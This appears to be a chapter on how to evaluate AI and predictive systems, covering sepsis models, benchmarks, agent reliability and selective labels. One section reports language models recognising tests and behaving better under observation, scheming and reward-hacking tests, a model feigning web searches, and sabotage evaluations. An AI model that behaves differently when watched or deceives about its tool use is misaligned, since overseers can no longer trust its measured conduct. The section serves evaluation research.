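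Leakage occurs when a test contains information that the system will not have when it is used, or when test items were also in the training data. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtle case in building models that predict which antibiotics will work before the laboratory results arrive. In the raw Stanford records, 54% of laboratory orders appeared to follow an antibiotic given the same day. The records listed days but not hours, so many of those drugs may have been the doctor's response to the suspected infection. A model could have used these records on the test, but they would not yet exist when a doctor consulted it. After the researchers deleted all same-day records, the typical gap since a patient's last antibiotic rose from 0 to 70 days.

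Finally, a test set can go out of date. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. (Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.) When they tested on later patients instead of a random selection from the same years, the AUROC fell by about 0.04. Change can also be abrupt. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that Epic's sepsis alerts jumped at 24 American hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

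### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model was already in use at hundreds of hospitals when an outside team published a large test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) used records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. At the alarm setting tested, the model missed 1,709 of these, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it caught, was 33%. It raised an alarm in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alarms were right. It picked out just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

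The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The gap reflects differences in how sepsis was labeled as well as differences between the patients. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had used billing records to decide who had sepsis, and counted its onset from the moment a clinician acted. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. Nobody can tell from the two figures alone how much the labels and the patients each contributed to the gap.

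Later tests showed that the model's performance also depended on the hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes one study of nine hospitals, where AUROCs ran from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Across all the studies they found, Patel and colleagues put the average at 0.65. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

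Epic released a rebuilt version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems after each had tuned and installed it. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version beat the old one at every site. This is a real improvement, though doctors could see the alerts and may have ordered more of the tests and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

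Despite a good AUROC, most alarms were false. When the alarm was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alarms were correct, depending on the site. The score needed to reach that sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so if Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases than it expected. The AUROC does not show this difference because it measures only how well a model ranks patients against others from the same site.

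The result also depends on what counts as one case. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so a test can judge whole hospital stays or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned new version both ways in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using three hospitals around Boston where doctors could not see the scores. The AUROC was 0.86 by stay but 0.62 by prediction, and the share of alarms that were correct was 14.5% by stay but about 4% by prediction. They argue that judging by stay overstates the model's performance, partly because patients without sepsis go home sooner and have fewer chances to set off a false alarm. The figures by prediction are more relevant to a nurse who has to answer each alarm.

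### Carrying results to a new site

The antibiotic models provide a cleaner measure of how performance changes when a model is used at a new medical centre, because one team defined the labels for all four centres. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained models on Stanford's patients and tested them at the other three. The results were uneven. In the worst case they report, the score of a model for the antibiotic vancomycin fell from 0.838 at Stanford to 0.738 in North Carolina. This means that, given one infection the drug could treat and one it could not, the model ranked the pair wrongly 26% of the time instead of 16%.

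Training on all four centres together produced similar results across them, but those results do not show how the system would perform at a hospital that contributed no training data.

How well a model transfers between two hospitals can depend on the direction. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* compares three Dutch hospitals' models for predicting which patients will return to intensive care or die after leaving it. It reports that at Maasstad Ziekenhuis, a model from another hospital, OLVG, did almost as well as the local one (an AUROC of 0.705 against 0.709), but the Maasstad model scored 0.689 at OLVG, where the local model scored 0.740. This is probably because OLVG's patients included people like Maasstad's as well as others unlike any in the Maasstad model's training data.

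Some models perform well outside the health system they came from. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a test of Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in a different health system. Another review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, calls the model's performance there strong but says such results remain uncommon.

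A hospital can run its own test, but it often has too few cases for a reliable result. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, one product caught between 43% and 86% of cases of a certain lung abnormality across four centres. Chance alone could explain the whole spread. One centre had only 14 patients with the abnormality, so a single miss there changed its result by seven percentage points. Some methods estimate the error rate at a new site without any labels, and a later section examines their assumptions.

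### Equal on the test, different in use

Even two models built in the same way from the same data can fail differently in a new setting. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on cases held out from the same source as the training data. Which model the developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start the training.

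Underspecification is a different problem from that of the entangled clinics. When the training data contains a misleading clue that improves the score, every well-trained model should learn it, and all of them should fail in the same way once the clue disappears. When a procedure is underspecified, there may be a sound model that scores as well as the unsound ones, but the developer can't use the test to pick it out.

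D'Amour and colleagues retrained models, changing only arbitrary training choices, and then gave them stress tests. These tests measure performance on a particular group of patients, images from a new kind of camera, or slightly altered inputs. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, models that scored nearly the same on ordinary tests performed differently on the stress tests.

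Suppose a test set has 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones. One model makes 9 errors on the easy cases and 20 on the hard ones, while another makes 20 on the easy cases and 9 on the hard ones. Both have an error rate of 2.9% on the test. If half the cases in actual use were hard, the first model would be wrong 10.5% of the time and the second 5.6%. A tester can find this difference by scoring the easy and hard cases separately, but can't find a difference that appears only on a kind of case the test lacks.

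Underspecification makes the consequences of an unrepresentative test harder to predict. A developer who knows how one model performed in a new setting cannot assume that a model from the next training run will perform the same there. Underspecification does not undermine a representative test, because two models with the same error rate in the target population are equally good there by definition.

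Models from different hospitals can also give the same patient different risk scores. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) compares hour-by-hour risk scores from models trained at two American institutions. For a typical patient, the two institutions' scores had a correlation of only 0.54 to 0.59, compared with about 0.9 for models from the same institution. For roughly one patient in seven or eight, one institution's scores tended to rise when the other's fell.

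### A fleet enters a new city

When a self-driving fleet enters a city for the first time, insurers must set a premium before there is any local record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) analyzes 648 crashes of Waymo cars over about 116 million miles in four urban areas. The crash rates per million miles were 2.9 in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin, including crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

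Actuaries have a standard way to combine a place's own record with the average of other places:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

The weight Z lies between 0 and 1. It rises with the amount of local experience and when places differ greatly, because the average is then a poor estimate for any one place. Phoenix, with 47 million miles, had a weight of only 0.46. Austin, with 7 million miles, had a weight of 0.12, so its estimate was 6.1 crashes per million miles, much closer to the average of 5.6 than to its own rate of 10.2.

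A new city has no record, so Z is zero and the method returns the average. Jang tried to improve on this by measuring how closely cities resemble one another in their streets, population, travel habits and past crashes. By this measure, Miami is most like San Francisco. The model's central estimate for Miami was 0.68 crashes per million miles, with a 95% range from 0.045 to 11.3, so the upper end is about 250 times the lower.

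The central estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver were well below the lowest rate in the four observed cities, which is hard to believe. A likely reason is that the formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the version involved in about 99% of the crashes multiplies the rate by roughly six. Including that factor would raise the three estimates to between about 4 and 7 and probably narrow their ranges.

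The more lasting difficulty is that there are only four cities. Jang held out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Predictions that used the measure of resemblance were no better than predictions that treated the cities as interchangeable. Simulations suggested that, if the measure does help, it would take about 12 cities to have an 80% chance of showing it. More miles in the same four cities would not solve the problem, because the sample size that matters for predicting crashes in a new city is the number of cities.

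Testing a model on many patients at a few hospitals can leave its performance at another hospital uncertain. The nine hospitals that tested Epic's first model studied hundreds of thousands of patients between them, but if they were a random sample of hospitals, a tenth could expect an AUROC anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.82. Knowing that the tenth resembles one of the nine would help. *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) finds, in simulations and tests on real data, that a method for borrowing information from other sites works best when one of them resembles the target site. But according to the paper, developers can rarely know in advance whether the link between a patient's characteristics and the outcome will be the same at the new site.

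### Whether a hard test is safer

If the mix of cases in use is uncertain, it seems prudent to test on the hardest ones. A system that is wrong on 20% of hard cases should be wrong less often on ordinary ones, so the hard test should give an upper limit on the error rate in use. This holds in the worked example, where the error rate in use is 10.5%.

But the limit holds only if no important group of cases in actual use is harder for the system than the test cases, and people usually choose hard cases by what they find hard themselves. A doctor may easily diagnose a patient who arrives visibly ill, but Epic's model can't score that patient reliably until the blood count comes back. Specially written cases can also look artificial, and some language models can detect when they are being tested (see the next section).

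A hard test can also favour the wrong system. Suppose system A is wrong on 1% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, and system B on 5% and 15%. A test made up only of hard cases would favour B, but A would make fewer errors in use if 90% of real cases were easy.

| Share of hard cases in use | Error rate of A | Error rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 6.0% |
| 44% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
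| 100% (the hard test) | 20% | 15% |

B makes fewer errors on the hard test, but A makes fewer errors overall when less than about 44% of cases are hard. In the first row, an organisation that chose B for safety would make twice as many errors as it would with A.

A test set with many difficult or serious cases can make a system look better than it is. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the new Epic model caught 60% of sepsis cases and correctly cleared 96% of other patients. Because sepsis was rare, only 20% of the model's alarms were correct. If half the patients in a test set had sepsis, 94% of the same model's alarms would be correct.

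Hard cases are still worth collecting, because a stress test can reveal a defect that a random sample would miss. They can also improve the estimate of the error rate if the tester reweights the results to match the mix of cases in use. If half the cases in use are hard, a random sample of 1,000 would estimate system A's error rate to within about 1.9 percentage points. A test with 200 easy cases and 800 hard ones, reweighted to the true mix, would estimate it to within 1.5. The tester has to sort cases into easy and hard before seeing which ones the system gets wrong, and know how often each kind arises. A hospital with a single-purpose model can often get those frequencies from its own records.

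## Testing general-purpose models, whose uses are open-ended

The developer of a general-purpose model has no such records for many of the ways people will use it. The same chatbot may check a patient's symptoms, draft a contract and write a program. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, point out that an older medical model might only find lung cancer on CT scans, so testers have one task to measure. A general-purpose model could have thousands of uses in health care alone.

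The mix of tasks also changes once people see what the model can do. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of simple requests and 15% of complicated ones wrong, and one request in ten is complicated. Its overall error rate is 3.3%. A new version halves both rates, users notice, and soon half their requests are complicated. The overall error rate rises to 4.25%, although the new version is better at both kinds of request. Testing it on the old mix of requests would have given an estimate of 1.65%.

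It is hard to say how much this happens in practice. The OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that the rate of a given kind of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Some of that variation may have come from changes OpenAI made after release rather than from users.

Testers can avoid part of the problem by not seeking a single figure for the whole model. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, recommend testing the model on particular uses, such as a doctor drafting a discharge summary. This gives testers a target population again, so the methods of the last section apply. It works best for a hospital that can restrict its staff to the uses it has tested. The developer of a public chatbot has much less control over how people use it, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues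 accept that people keep changing what they ask as they gain experience.

### What a benchmark score measures

Developers mostly report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The model's error rate in a particular use may be quite different from the roughly 26% it got wrong on the exam. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and physics, biology and computer science much of the rest, according to *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (The Conversation, 2026). The exam's designers chose those proportions, and no group of users is likely to send requests in the same proportions. The score can't be reweighted to match actual use, because nobody knows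 the proportions there and the exam leaves out many kinds of request.

Few benchmarks try to represent a population of tasks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They assessed construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. Only 17% of the benchmarks drew any items at random from a defined set of tasks, and 12% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

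Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate. Random sampling would still be uncommon if the true share of papers using it were twice as high. Sampling randomly from tasks that researchers defined also doesn't give a random sample of what users ask.

Bean and colleagues give an example of how a convenient source of test questions can mislead. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Those questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a good score is little evidence of how well a model does arithmetic with larger numbers.

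The choice of tasks can also decide which model looks best. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on about 100 programming tasks in unfamiliar code. The two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored at least 40 percentage points apart on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. A company whose work resembles either set of tasks could pick the wrong model if it relied on average scores. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that rankings of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a database) also vary with the judge that marks the work.

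Sometimes the tests contain errors. τ-bench tests agents on simulated customer-service work, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions. The agents' accuracy rose significantly without the faulty tasks.

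Benchmarks are still a reasonable way to find out whether a model can do something at all, and a model that fails most of a benchmark is probably a poor choice for similar work.

### Accuracy and consistency

Most benchmark scores come from a single attempt at each task, so they don't show whether the model would succeed again. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest would score about the same as one with an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt.

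| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks right on all five attempts | 90% | 59% |
| Tasks right on at least one of five attempts | 90% | 99.999% |
| Consistency score | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The last row uses a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. If p is the success rate on one task over repeated runs, the score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. It equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 when it succeeds in half of its runs on every task.

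If each customer asks once, both agents have an error rate of 10%, but they need different precautions. An organisation can learn which tasks agent A fails and give those to people. It can't do that with agent B, but if it can easily recognise a wrong answer, it can run the task again. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, and still be unacceptable without that check.

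Researchers ran 15 models five times on each task in τ-bench and in GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. They turned off deliberate randomness where possible. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run, and many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task.

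The results in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* look similar. Of 699 combinations of model and task, 26 earned full marks on all five runs and 14 earned nothing on all five. The other 94% fell in between. The benchmark gives partial credit, however, so only some of this is variation between runs.

Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published in November 2026, has 544 questions that people find easy, such as one that asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, it tests whether a model can answer each question, and slight variations of it, correctly every time. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, report that the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when an answer had to be right across repeats and variants. A model that always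 failed the same questions would have scored the same on both measures, so most of the questions that caused trouble were ones the models could also get right. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so neither figure shows how often the models err on everyday questions.

Newer models seem steadier on simple choices. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models either a sure number of tokens or a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and found the sure amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble. They repeated this with dozens of rewordings. When they left out the most variable fifth of the rewordings, the amount barely changed for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Mikaelson and colleagues think this is because newer models increasingly calculate the expected value. That may explain why the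 improvement is so much clearer here than in the work of Rabanser and colleagues. A gamble over tokens calls for one obvious calculation, while a request to find something on the web can go wrong at many points.

### How errors add up over a long task

According to the OpenAI study, an agent's run can involve hundreds of calls to tools. If every step has the same probability e of a mistake, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps correctly is

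(1 − e)^n

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

An error rate that is excellent for a single answer can therefore be far too high for a long task. To finish 95% of 200-step tasks, an agent could make only about one mistake every 3,900 steps.

The formula is often too pessimistic, because mistakes tend to cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose that 90% of tasks have no errors, and each step of the remaining 10% has a 10% chance of error. The average error rate per step is still 1%, but the agent completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Agents can also correct themselves. An agent that made mistakes on 1% of steps but fixed 90% of those mistakes would also complete about 90% of 100-step tasks.

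It can also be too optimistic. If a tester measures an error rate of 1% over the first ten steps, but the rate rises to 3% for the next 90 as the work gets more complicated, the chance of success over all 100 steps is 6%, rather than the 37% that a constant 1% rate would give.

Assuming that errors are independent is particularly dangerous when people rely on repeated checks to catch them. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only one in a thousand, but three checks that miss the same errors would still miss 10%. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested repetition by asking models questions from the American law-school admission test five times each and taking the majority answer. On a set of 1,037 questions, this corrected only 18 of GPT-5's first answers. When the leading models got a question wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer all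 five times.

Those models behaved like agent A, whereas the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were closer to agent B. Testers can't assume either pattern for a new kind of work, so it is safer to run whole tasks several times and count the failures than to multiply error rates for single steps. However, long tasks are expensive to run, so they provide fewer cases.

### When a model recognises a test

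Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In the formula for the average loss, R = E[c(d(X), Y)], the system's decision d depends only on the case X. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its decision also depends on S, the cues in the setting that distinguish a test from the live service. A tester can then draw every case from real use and still estimate R wrongly, because S differs between the two settings.

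Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of the cases it classifies as real use and in none of the cases it classifies as tests. It classifies 95% of tests correctly and misclassifies 5% of real requests as tests. The measured rate will be 0.1%, but the rate in use will be 1.9%. Testing more cases would make the 0.1% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 1.9%.

More realistic wording helps only if it removes the cues that the model uses to recognize a test, and those cues may be small differences in the setting. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Many of the tests were recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

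A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In tests for scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in its written reasoning in 27% of runs. The figure was 1.2% in tests for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, and 0.018% in real conversations. If a model always wrote down that it recognised a test, a tester could discard those runs and use the rest. In the invented example, that would leave 50 of the 1,000 test cases, with one expected violation among them. But the model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the remaining cases may differ from real ones in other ways.

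Models appear to be getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 far better at this than its predecessors, and that the later Mythos Preview seemed to show more awareness than Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes a similar finding from OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

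The effect of a model's awareness of being tested on its behaviour is harder to measure than the awareness itself. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. According to Transformer, Anthropic's researchers concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour under observation was not malicious. The motive matters for judging the model, but the estimate drawn from the tests is equally wrong whatever the motive. A model that suspected a test just as often in ordinary use would pose less of a problem, since its behaviour in tests would carry over. The OpenAI figures suggest that GPT-5.2, at least, did not suspect tests equally often in both settings.

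A model's awareness that it is being tested probably distorts measurements of conduct more than measurements of skill. A model that recognises a test can refrain from cheating, but recognising the test won't help it read a blurred scan. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of conduct in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage by any model it tested, but cautioned that evaluation awareness is increasing. The result is reassuring only to the extent that the models believed the laboratory was real.

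Tests can also miss bad conduct because they do not include the situations that would elicit it. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had found no sign of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits. Anthropic did not attribute the failure to the models' awareness of being tested, and the simpler explanation may be that nobody had tried such an exercise before.

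### Tests built from real conversations

Sampling from real traffic addresses two problems with testing, that the mix of requests is unknown and that tests look artificial. In OpenAI's simulations, a new model continued real conversations, and an AI judge checked its replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The study used about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

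GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. The simulation's forecasts were also better than those from a hard test made up of messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases where the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times, while the hard test did so seven times, which is close to chance.

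The predicted sizes were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the planned statistical test found no overall advantage over simply forecasting no change. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

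Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. So changes in what users asked between these releases added fairly little error to the forecasts. This is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar models, so it is weak evidence about a release that lets people do something new.

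The sample also excluded business accounts, programmers who connect to the model through their own software, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Each simulation stopped after one reply, so it could not show how users would respond to the new model.

Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so the study tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. That is surprisingly accurate for such old conversations, but the comparison covers only OpenAI's chatbot and may not hold for other companies or for agents.

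Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI used another model to simulate the tools' responses. When that second model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a record of past tool calls, an AI judge mistook the simulation for the real session 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%. The researchers had about 120,000 of their colleagues' coding sessions to work from, but a new tool would have no past calls to copy.

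Rare harms are also likely to be missing from the sample. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Testers could oversample risky conversations or extrapolate from near misses, but both approaches start from conversations that people have already had. They therefore offer little help with a failure that arises only when users get a tool that no earlier model could use.

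## Decisions whose correct answer is never observed

Every method so far needs a label for each test case, even if somebody has to wait or pay for it. Some decisions never get one, because the decision determines whether anybody sees the outcome. A bank that refuses a loan does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, the defendant cannot miss the court date, so nobody finds out whether jail was necessary.

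Researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes that are observed only if the decision goes a certain way. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail to show why such labels make predictions hard to evaluate. Outcomes are known only for the defendants judges chose to release, who are not a random sample of all defendants. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) describes the same problem in comparing an algorithm with judges. If the algorithm would release someone the judge jailed, no record shows what that person would have done. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives another example from child-protection hotlines, where the outcome is known only if a worker decides to follow up on a call.

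A selective label is missing because observing it would have required somebody to make the opposite decision. This distinguishes it from a delayed label, such as whether a mortgage defaults in its tenth year, which can be obtained by waiting, and from a disputed label, such as the diagnosis for a scan that two doctors read differently, which can be settled by asking a third doctor.

Verification bias is an older medical term for a closely related problem, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. Suppose a system flags 100 of 1,000 patients as probably having a disease. Doctors order the definitive test for all 100, and 60 have the disease. They also test 90 of the other 900, and four have it. Among the tested patients, the system caught 60 of 64 cases, or 94%. But if those 90 patients were typical of the 900, about 40 unflagged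 patients had the disease, and the system caught only 60% of all cases. If the doctors picked the 90 because they looked ill, the true figure is somewhere in between.

### What the missing outcomes allow

Suppose a model approves 700 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 35 of them default. It refuses the other 300. If all 300 would have defaulted, the model made 35 mistakes. If all 300 would have repaid, it made 335. Its overall error rate therefore lies between 3.5% and 33.5%. In general, if a share s of cases have labels and the error rate among those cases is e, the overall error rate R satisfies

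s·e ≤ R ≤ s·e + (1 − s)

With a million applicants in the same proportions, the range would still run from 3.5% to 33.5%. Its width comes entirely from the refusals, so collecting more data of the same kind would not narrow it.

Assumptions can narrow the range. The bank might assume that refused applicants would default at least as often as approved ones, which is reasonable if the model is any good. At least 5% of the 300, or 15 people, would then have defaulted. This lowers the upper end of the range only to 32%.

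A single figure requires much stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives one by assuming that cases with the same recorded details have the same risk whether or not their outcomes are known, and that every kind of case had some chance of its outcome being known. Both assumptions are doubtful for bail. Judges see how defendants behave in court, which the data omit. Suppose that among defendants with identical files, judges release those who seem reliable, 10% of whom miss their trial, and jail the others, 40% of whom would have missed it. An evaluation based on the files would estimate a 10% risk for both groups. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden factors makes evaluations misleading.

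The second assumption fails when some cases look so clear that everyone decides them the same way. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that these cases never appear in the labelled data. One response is to use the experts' decision as the label wherever they reliably agree. That may work well for obvious cases, but if the experts share a prejudice, the labels will contain it and a model will score better on the test by copying it.

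Courts sometimes offer a better way around the problem, because judges differ in strictness and chance may decide who hears a case. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this variation in a technique they called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of them fail to appear. The algorithm ranks those 900 by risk and removes the riskiest 100, of whom 30 failed to appear. That leaves 800 releases and 60 failures. If a stricter judge released 800 of 1,000 similar defendants and 75 failed to appear, the algorithm did better at the same release rate. This comparison uses only known outcomes, but it can't show whether the algorithm would be right to release any of the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

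### Random exceptions

The bank can observe some of the missing outcomes by lending to some of the people its model would refuse. Suppose it picks 30 of the 300 at random, and 12 of them repay. That suggests that 40% of the refusals, or 120, were mistakes. Adding the 35 defaults among approved applicants gives 155 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, or 15.5%. Because the sample is small, the 95% range runs from roughly 10% to 21%, but this is less than half as wide as the range without these test loans.

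The bank has to choose the exceptions at random. If a manager overrides the model for applicants who make a good impression, those applicants will probably repay more often than the others it refused, and the model will look worse than it is. The bank also has to offer its ordinary loans. It could limit its losses by lending the 30 people less, but somebody who repays $500 might have defaulted on $5,000.

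Getting this information from the 30 exceptions costs the bank $48,000 if each default loses $3,000 and each repaid loan earns $500. Narrowing the range to about 13–18% would take 120 exceptions and cost four times as much.

A bank can lose less money by making more of its exceptions among applicants it expects to default less often. Suppose 100 of the refused applicants were near misses and 200 were clear refusals. The bank lends to 20 randomly chosen near misses, of whom 16 repay, and 10 randomly chosen clear refusals, of whom two repay. Each sampled near miss represents five applicants and each sampled clear refusal represents 20, so the estimate is again 80 + 40 = 120 wrong refusals. The estimate is about as precise as before, but 12 of the 30 loans default instead of 18.

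The ethics depend mostly on who bears the risk. A bank that lends to a random selection of applicants it would have rejected risks its own money, although a borrower who defaults can also end up worse off than if the bank had said no. An insurer that pays a random selection of the claims it would have denied does little harm to anyone but itself. Releasing defendants at random is much harder to justify, because the people they might hurt have not agreed to take part. In medicine, the definitive test may be dangerous, and giving it to patients who seem healthy would expose them to that danger mainly to estimate the error rate.

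Another objection is that fairness requires giving two people with the same application the same answer. This seems weak for loans, since the exceptions only help people the bank would otherwise have refused, and each of them has a known chance of being picked. The objection is stronger when the lottery decides who has to undergo something unpleasant, such as a fraud investigation.

An organisation can rule out exceptions for the most dangerous cases, but the error rate in those cases then stays unknown. If the bank never lends to 50 of the 300, those 50 people alone leave five percentage points of uncertainty in the overall error rate. That uncertainty may be acceptable for bail decisions. Random checks that review a decision without reversing it raise fewer of these problems (the section on monitoring after release covers such checks).

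### When the decision changes the outcome

Sometimes every case has a label, but the label measures the wrong thing. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hospital patients would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. An alarm flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 80 cases.

| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 100 | 60 |
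| Of these, flagged by the alarm | 80 | 40 |
| Share of cases caught | 80% | 67% |
| Share of alarms that look correct | 50% | 25% |

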